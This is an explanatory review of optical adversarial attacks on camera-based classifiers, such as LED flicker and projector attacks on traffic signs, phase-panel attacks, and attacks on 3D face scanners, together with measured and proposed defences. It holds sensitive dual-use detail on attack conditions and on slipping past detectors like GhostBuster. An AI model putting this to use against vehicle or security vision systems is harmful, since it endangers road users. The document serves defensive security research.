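GhostStripe did worse on reflective road signs than on matt ones in bright conditions, possibly because reflective signs don't scatter light evenly. Guo and colleagues think the reflective sheeting sent less of the LED light towards the camera, since the LEDs were near the bottom edge of the sign, and that it also reflected more daylight. In weaker daylight, the attack worked about equally well on both.

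A longer exposure brightens the pattern and the daylight equally, so it cannot restore lost contrast. It can also saturate bright pixels or, in a flicker attack, smear the stripes. In bench tests with a 1/500 s exposure, GhostStripe's targeted attack worked well only when the simulated distance to the sign was less than 17.5 m. With exposures of 1/750 s or shorter, it worked well over the whole range tested.

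Short exposures may cause trouble for projectors instead. Huang and Ling used a DLP projector, which has a micromirror chip. Most inexpensive DLP projectors show red, green and blue one after another and rely on the eye to blend them. A car camera that exposes each row for 1/1000 s might catch only part of this cycle and record the wrong colours. The OPAD tests on the stop sign varied the ISO setting but not the exposure time, so they do not show whether the pattern would still work at such short exposures.

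The phase attack has a light budget of its own, because the added optics waste light. A polariser blocks at least half of ordinary light. In Kim and colleagues' design, the light then meets the beam splitter twice, once on its way to the panel and once on its way to the sensor. If the splitter divides the light evenly, each pass keeps half. At most

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

of the light reaches the sensor. If someone added such optics to an existing camera, it would need about eight times the exposure to produce an equally bright picture, and its owner might notice the darker, noisier or more blurred images. A system designed around a phase panel already allows for this loss.

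### Access to the scene and the model

A projector attack needs a clear path from the projector to the object, and the camera must see the side that the projector lights. The attacker must also calibrate on the real scene, using six photographs for OPAD and 500 for SPAA. These photographs capture one arrangement of projector, object and camera, so moving any of the three can make the calibration wrong. Calibration is also conspicuous, since SPAA projects hundreds of colourful pictures for three minutes.

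In the main trials of both attacks, the calibration camera also took the pictures the classifier had to label. A real attacker would usually have to calibrate with a second camera near the victim's. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested part of this problem by moving the camera and changing its settings, but a different camera model could also respond differently to colour. Changes in daylight between calibration and attack are another difficulty.

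Li and colleagues built the scanner they attacked, so they knew its layout exactly. An attacker who used their second-projector method on someone else's scanner would have to work out that scanner's layout and place the extra projector within view of the person's face during the scan.

Most of these attacks also require access to the model's internals, which Marcinkevage says attackers will very rarely have. The method in *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* works without that access but still needs the model's score for every label.

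Even in the black-box version of Guo and colleagues' attack, the attacker has a working copy of the sign classifier and can submit many altered images to it, but can't see how it computes its answers. Nobody could do this with the computer in a passing car, so the attacker would need to get the software beforehand. Guo and colleagues suggest public code, reverse engineering or deceiving someone who has access. GhostStripe also needs the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate. The attack is difficult without these values, but data sheets often list them.

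The LED attack by Sayles and colleagues needs less preparation at the scene because its stripes do not have to line up with particular points on the object.

### Access to a phase panel

In Kim and colleagues' set-up, an ordinary camera lens forms an image, and two more lenses, each with a focal length of 100 mm, relay it past the panel to the sensor. The light therefore travels about 40 cm between the first image and the sensor, so the set-up is too long to hide inside a phone or a small security camera.

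That leaves instruments that already contain a phase panel. Kim and colleagues mention panels used in lithography, simulations of atmospheric turbulence, and optical tweezers, which hold tiny particles in a laser beam. Northern Arizona University's *Thorlabs EXULUS-HD2HP Spatial Light Modulator* describes one panel in a university laboratory. Its uses include beam shaping, optical trapping and holography.

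Few of these systems meet the conditions for the attack, which needs a panel in the light that forms the image and software that then interprets that image. In optical tweezers, for instance, the panel normally shapes the laser that holds the particle, so changing it would not add a designed blur to the camera's picture. Microscopes come closer to meeting the conditions when they use a panel to correct blur, to keep a greater depth of the specimen in focus, or to measure how much thin specimens delay light. Kim and colleagues suggest programs that enhance microscope images and programs that classify holograms as future targets, but their experiments included neither.

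The panel at Northern Arizona University receives its phase patterns as a video signal, much as a monitor receives a picture. An attacker who took over the computer sending this signal could change the pattern without entering the laboratory.

### Bench demonstrations and road tests

The published tests of SPAA, of both kinds of phase attack, and of the attacks on Li and colleagues' scanner took place on benches or in laboratories. The abstract of *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* does not specify whether any tests were outdoors. OPAD worked outdoors on a stop sign, but the sign and camera were stationary.

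GhostStripe has the most detailed test in motion, in which a real car drove towards real signs at up to 30 km/h. Guo and colleagues also built a 3.6 m indoor track at one-tenth scale, where they could control the light and exposure. The attack became less effective as they turned up the studio lamps, although even their brightest setting was far dimmer than direct sunlight.

The GhostStripe results show how much less often an attack can succeed on the road than in computer tests. The table gives success rates for the stop sign. GhostStripe1 succeeds when the sign gets any wrong label, while GhostStripe2 succeeds only when the label is "priority road". The road figures are the average share of video frames in which the attack succeeded at about 10 km/h.

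| Version | While computing the signal | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe1, white-box | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| GhostStripe1, black-box | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| GhostStripe2, white-box | 100% | 83.2% |
| GhostStripe2, black-box | 100% | 82.4% |

The losses are modest, partly because the system keeps adjusting its light to the car's position. A projector showing a fixed pattern doesn't adjust this way, so these figures give little evidence of how OPAD or SPAA would perform against a moving camera.

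The car's speed also limits the time available for the attack. The camera could see the whole sign from 32 m down to 10 m. A car covers those 22 m in about 8 seconds at 10 km/h and 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, which Guo and colleagues did not test, it would take 1.6 seconds. They judged the stability of the labels over 1.5-second periods, the length that Baidu's Apollo driving system uses for decisions about traffic lights, so at 50 km/h the attack would have to work almost as soon as the sign came into view. They also warn that very fast cars may require quicker communication between the sensors and the lights.

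*Rolling Colors* reports keeping a laser aimed at the camera of a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. The attack on traffic-light recognition succeeded 28.4% of the time on average, well below GhostStripe's rates, although the two attacks had different targets.

Guo and colleagues measured the sign classifier's labels but did not test whether a self-driving car would act on them. They explain that publicly available driving software responds to traffic lights but does not read signs as it drives, so they had no complete system to test. The DoubleStar experiments with false depth went further and showed that projected light changed how a flying drone behaved.

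## Detecting and resisting optical attacks

Most papers that present optical attacks test no defence. Researchers have tested a few defences, mainly on traffic signs, and the rest are proposals. Tests against digital noise are a poor substitute for tests against optical attacks. Fang and colleagues note in their survey that cameras tend to lose very small perturbations, so most physical attacks make changes large enough for people to see. A filter that removes faint noise may therefore leave a projected pattern or a coloured stripe intact.

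### Light projected on the scene

Brighter surroundings weaken projector attacks, and this is one of the few defences that researchers have measured. *SLAP* (2020), by Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, describes a projector attack that stops models from recognising a stop sign. As the light on the sign rose from 120 to 600 lux, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 13% of video frames for a classifier trained on German signs, and from 100% to 69% for one trained on American signs. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that bright surroundings quickly weaken such attacks, and advises attackers to wait until the light is below 400 lux.

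A lamp aimed at the sign could provide 600 lux at night, though it would use electricity and cause some glare. An attacker could respond with a stronger projector. In 120 lux of ambient light, Lovisotto and colleagues needed about 800 lux from the projector for consistent success. They calculate that a $44,379 model could deliver this from 13 m away. If the attack needs the same ratio at 600 lux, the projector would have to deliver 4,000 lux, and the same model would have to be within about 6 m of the sign.

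Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest two related defences but test neither. One is to light an object so that its key features are close to saturation in the camera's image. A projector can only add light, so it could barely change them. But a saturated feature loses detail, and a camera with automatic exposure would darken the image until the feature was no longer saturated. Even then, the extra light would help, because the projector would supply a smaller share of the total.

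Their other suggestion is to light the object constantly with a known pattern. They don't say how the defender should use it. One possibility is to take two photographs, one with the defender's own lamp on and one with it off, and subtract them:

(L + P + b) − (P + b) = L

A defender can photograph an object with a lamp on and again with it off, then subtract the second image from the first. This removes the attacker's projected light and the background, so the classifier receives an image lit only by the lamp. The method fails if the camera saturates, or if the object moves or the attacker changes the pattern between the photographs. In sunlight, the lamp's light reaching the camera would be small compared with the noise.

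Comparing two exposure settings is less useful against a steady projector, because exposure affects the pattern and the background equally. A very short exposure might still reveal a projector that shows its colours one after another.

Comparing viewpoints is a stronger check, although recent attacks have weakened it. *VIPA* fooled classifiers from new positions in 75% of untargeted trials. For one object, these positions ranged from 57 degrees to the left to 47 degrees to the right. But an untargeted attack can produce a different wrong label from each position, and the disagreement would raise an alarm. The attacker therefore needs the same wrong label from every position, and VIPA's targeted attacks succeeded in only 32% of trials. Defenders would need to know how often several cameras would agree on the wrong label, which the paper doesn't report.

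A second kind of sensor can check features that the attacker's light doesn't change. A laser scanner could confirm that a sign has eight sides, but it couldn't read the number on a round speed-limit sign. Depth sensors also have weaknesses, as the DoubleStar attack on stereo cameras showed. With a detailed map that lists every sign, a vehicle could look signs up instead of sensing them. Guo and colleagues consider such maps costly to make and update, and the maps may not include temporary signs at roadworks.

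### Flicker and the rolling shutter

*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks* proposes checking whether detections stay consistent over time, because a brief attack causes sudden changes. Guo and colleagues tested a check of this kind against GhostStripe, their LED attack on traffic signs. For each window of 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds, the detector computes the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

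where pₖ is the share of frames with label k. The result is zero if every frame has the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. An attack escaped detection only if every window stayed below the threshold.

| Attack | False alarms on sequences without an attack | Attacks that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe1 (untargeted) | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| GhostStripe1 | 1% | 27.8% |
| GhostStripe1 | 15% | 4% |
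| GhostStripe2 (targeted) | under 0.2% | 73.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | 19.5% | 13.4% |

The detector would raise a false alarm on roughly one clean sequence in 19 if it were set to catch about 70% of the targeted attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that lacked GhostStripe's timing control. No threshold can catch an attack that produces the same wrong label in every frame, because the entropy of the labels is zero.

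GhostBuster, a defence that Guo and colleagues developed in 2025, looks for the stripes. It crops the image to the sign, separates colour from brightness, and compares each row with the next. Where two stripes meet, the colour values rise or fall together across the whole row, which rarely happens on a clean sign. GhostBuster raises an alarm if such rows cover more than 10% of the sign's height. It ignores the top and bottom fifths, where a sign's own borders can look like stripes.

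On images from real drives, this detector caught 95.9% of the attacked signs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. A small neural network trained for the same task was perfect on simulated stripes but caught only 73.8% of the real ones, which suggests that simulated attacks are an unreliable test of a defence.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.5% per image, a car that films a sign for 8 seconds at 30 frames per second would wrongly flag three or four of its 240 images on average. The software should therefore wait for several alarms in a row before alerting the driver.

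After an alarm, a second network processes the image to remove the stripes. Guo and colleagues used CycleGAN, which learns to convert one type of image into another without needing matched pairs. After restoration, the classifier correctly labelled 70.8% of the real attacked images it had previously mislabelled. Restoring clean signs caused no errors.

With GhostBuster both detecting attacks and restoring images, the classifier still mislabelled at least 20% of frames in 47.1% of the drives, and it made no mistakes in 5.8%. Detection works much better than restoration, so the restored image is best used as a stopgap until the driver takes over. The two steps together take 24.4 milliseconds on a computer often used in self-driving cars, which fits within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

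Guo and colleagues ran GhostBuster on recordings of earlier attacks, so the attacker could not adapt. An attacker who knew GhostBuster's rules could look for a signal with fewer stripes to stay under the 10% limit. GhostBuster would also miss most attacks that don't produce stripes. Flickering street lamps could produce stripes that cause false alarms, although Guo and colleagues saw none on signs in a survey of city roads.

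Changing how the camera exposes its rows addresses the cause of the stripes. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so flicker changes the brightness or colour of the whole picture instead of striping it. Global shutters cost more, and they don't stop attacks that alternate whole projected pictures. Exposing the rows in a shuffled order would scatter the stripes, but the order would have to change unpredictably, because an attacker who knew it could rearrange the light signal to match. Guo and colleagues discuss both options but didn't test either against GhostStripe.

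Varying the exposure time is cheaper, but small variations would achieve little because, in laboratory tests, signals computed for one short exposure worked over a wide range of others. Exposures long enough to smear the stripes would also blur pictures taken from a moving car. The attack would usually fail on a second camera with different specifications. In Baidu's Apollo system, however, the wide-angle camera serves only as a backup to the telephoto camera when reading traffic lights. If a car used the same arrangement for signs, the attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera.

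### Infrared light

A filter in front of the sensor blocks most infrared light before it can affect the image. According to Guo and colleagues, one attack that reflects an infrared laser off traffic signs works only on cameras without such a filter.

Even an imperfect infrared filter makes the attack much harder. If a filter lets through 1% of the infrared, the attacker needs 100 times the power for the same effect. The LEDs in the *Invisible Mask* cap already put more power on the wearer's skin than sunlight does, so a hundredfold increase would not be feasible.

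Many security cameras move their infrared-blocking filter aside at night to see by infrared lamps, which leaves them open to infrared attacks during those hours. The filter also doesn't block visible light, and it may let through light near the edge of the visible range, such as the 685 nm laser used in one pair of attack glasses.

### Changes inside the camera

Kim and colleagues leave protection against their phase attack to future work. The most direct check is to measure the camera's point spread function (PSF). The camera's owner photographs a pinhole lit from behind and compares the image with an earlier photograph taken when the system was known to be clean.

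A test for ordinary blur may miss the attack because its delays are only about a sixth as large as those of the lens faults that Kim and colleagues used for comparison. In an otherwise perfect lens, defocus of ±3 radians reduces the peak of the PSF to

(sin 3 / 3)² ≈ 0.002

of its normal height, whereas a smooth ripple of ±0.5 radian leaves 88%. The contrast would be less extreme on a sensor whose pixels are wider than the central dot, but a test set to notice a collapsed peak could easily pass the attack.

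The remaining 12% of the light is also hard to see. Suppose a complicated pattern spreads it evenly over 100 faint ghosts, each with 0.12% of the light. If the central dot just reaches the maximum value of 255 and pixel values are proportional to light, each ghost has a value of

255 × 0.0012 / 0.88 ≈ 0.35

which rounds to zero. A second photograph with 50 times the exposure would saturate the centre but raise each ghost to about 17 grey levels.

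Comparing ordinary pictures doesn't reliably distinguish the attack from harmless lens faults. In Kim and colleagues' tests, both lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM) by about the same amount, so an alarm strict enough to catch the attack would also go off for ordinary blur.

An attacker who controls the phase panel could display a clean pattern during the test and a malicious one afterwards. To detect this, the owner could keep a tiny lamp in one corner of every image. The blur is nearly the same across the image, so a malicious pattern would add ghosts around the lamp too. If a microscope's panel corrects for a different specimen each time, the software would have to calculate the expected point spread function (PSF) from the intended correction.

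Securing the computer that controls the panel is probably easier. The owner can keep it off the network, set it to accept only digitally signed patterns, and log each pattern the panel displays. Limiting the size of the delays wouldn't help, because legitimate corrections often use larger delays than the attack does. None of these measures would stop an insider with permission to sign patterns.

Scratches and aperture masks don't involve a controller, so the owner has to inspect the lens or compare two cameras. The SLASH experiments with scratched covers suggest that a comparison could work by day, when the strongest attack shifted a distance estimate by far more than the difference between two clean cameras' estimates. At night, the clean cameras' estimates differed more, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher. An attacker who scratched both lenses might avoid the alarm.

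### Structured-light scanners

A defence for a scanner has to cover both routes that *Face De-Identification* describes: altered patterns and added outside light. Switching to a recogniser that uses depth images instead of 3D points does not solve the problem, because *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that Li and colleagues' attack on 3D face recognition worked on both kinds. The checks below are proposals based on how a scanner calculates depth, not measured results.

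Taking several shifted photographs already cancels a steady outside pattern, at the cost of making the person keep still for longer. The photographs also allow a consistency check. With four shifts of a quarter of a cycle, an undisturbed pixel satisfies

I₁ + I₃ = I₂ + I₄

because both sides equal twice the average brightness. Light that changes irregularly between photographs usually breaks this equality.

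An attacker could pass the check by using a second projector to show stripes of the same width and shifting them in step with the scanner's. The two sets of stripes add up to another smooth wave, so the equality still holds but the fringe phase is wrong. The scanner could prevent this by choosing its shifts at random for each scan, so that the attacker could not match them. It would then need at least four photographs, because three are just enough to find the phase and leave no extra measurement for the check.

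Random shifts don't help if the attacker has taken over the scanner's own projector. The phase shifting attack moves the stripes by the same amount in every photograph, so the equality holds. A second set of stripes with a different width wouldn't reveal the attack either if the attacker moved both sets to match.

A second camera could reveal an altered stripe pattern. Both cameras record the same altered stripe on the same spot of skin, so the system can match that spot across the two images and triangulate its true depth without using the projector's position. The altered pattern corrupts only the depth calculated from the projector column, so the two depths would disagree. This defense requires adding and calibrating another camera, and someone who can alter the scanner's software could disable the comparison.

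A scanner could detect forged dots, like those in the DepthFake attack, by switching off its own projector for one frame. Any dots still visible would have to come from another source. To evade this check, the attacker would need to detect the pause and switch off at the same moment. Changing the pattern with every scan would also prevent the attacker from preparing the forged dots in advance.

### Defences in the model

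Lovisotto and colleagues tested three general defences against real projected light. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. The researchers made the attacked images with a simple digital attack rather than projected patterns. Input randomisation resizes and pads each image at random, which can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack hid the stop sign.

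| Classifier and light level | No defence | Adversarial training | Input randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, 120 lux | 100.0% | 20.2% | 99.6% |
| German signs, 300 lux | 56.5% | 48.2% | 86.8% |
| German signs, 600 lux | 12.8% | 10.9% | 51.4% |
| American signs, 120 lux | 100.0% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| American signs, 300 lux | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| American signs, 600 lux | 69.1% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

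Adversarial training almost eliminated the attack on the American classifier and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than half a percentage point. On the German classifier, it helped greatly in dim light but little at 300 lux.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because Lovisotto and colleagues computed the patterns for the original classifiers and then tried them on newly trained ones. Changing the network can be enough to defeat a pattern. At 120 lux, for example, patterns made for the American classifier fooled the ordinary German one in only 6.8% of frames. The experiment needed two more tests, one on classifiers retrained without adversarial examples and one with patterns computed for the hardened classifiers. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts.

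Input randomisation failed because the search for the pattern had already allowed for such changes. Randomisation also made the classifiers less accurate, so some of the missed signs in bright light were probably ordinary errors.

The third defence, SentiNet, finds the part of an image that most influenced the label and pastes it onto other images. If a small patch changes their labels too, SentiNet treats it as an attack. SentiNet failed to detect between 93% and 100% of the attacked frames. The projected pattern covers much of the sign, and a large piece of a genuine sign can also change the label of another image, so SentiNet cannot distinguish an attacked sign from a genuine one.

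Using several classifiers together offers less protection than it seems to if the attacker knows which ones they are. In the *VIPA* experiments, untargeted attack patterns computed for all three classifiers at once fooled each one 74.9% of the time on average, compared with 67.1% for patterns computed for that classifier alone. Classifiers unknown to the attacker are more useful. Li and colleagues' CAPAA attack fooled unfamiliar classifiers in 29% to 58% of trials, but an attack on a group would go unnoticed only if all its classifiers made the same mistake.

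Keeping a model secret isn't a reliable defense by itself either. Lovisotto and colleagues tried their patterns on Google's commercial image-recognition service without access to its model. Patterns made for the detector YOLOv3 hid the stop sign in every frame tested at 120 lux and in 24% at 600 lux. They tested only frames taken within 6 m, because the service missed most of the more distant signs even without an attack.

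In compressive imaging, a panel applies a series of known patterns to the light, and a detector records one or a few totals for each. Software then reconstructs the picture by finding a simple image that fits these measurements, which are fewer than its pixels. Faint, noise-like perturbations fit a simple image poorly, so the reconstruction may leave them out. Kravets, Javidi and Stern (2021) used an SLM for such a defence in *Compressive imaging for defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks*. Kim and colleagues note that it addresses attacks made in the digital domain. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) proposes a software method that picks a reconstruction technique to suit the type of digital attack.

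There is little reason to expect compressive cameras to give the same protection against optical attacks. Projected light is physically present on the object, so the camera measures it as it measures paint. The phase attack preserves the picture's natural textures, which the reconstruction is designed to keep. An SLM in the camera would also need a secure controller, because Kim and colleagues' attack starts at the controller.

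*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* reports that earlier studies of how well vision-language models cope with changes in lighting were generally limited to digital images. Before relying on a defence tested only on digital images, a developer would need to repeat the test with a real lamp or projector and a camera.
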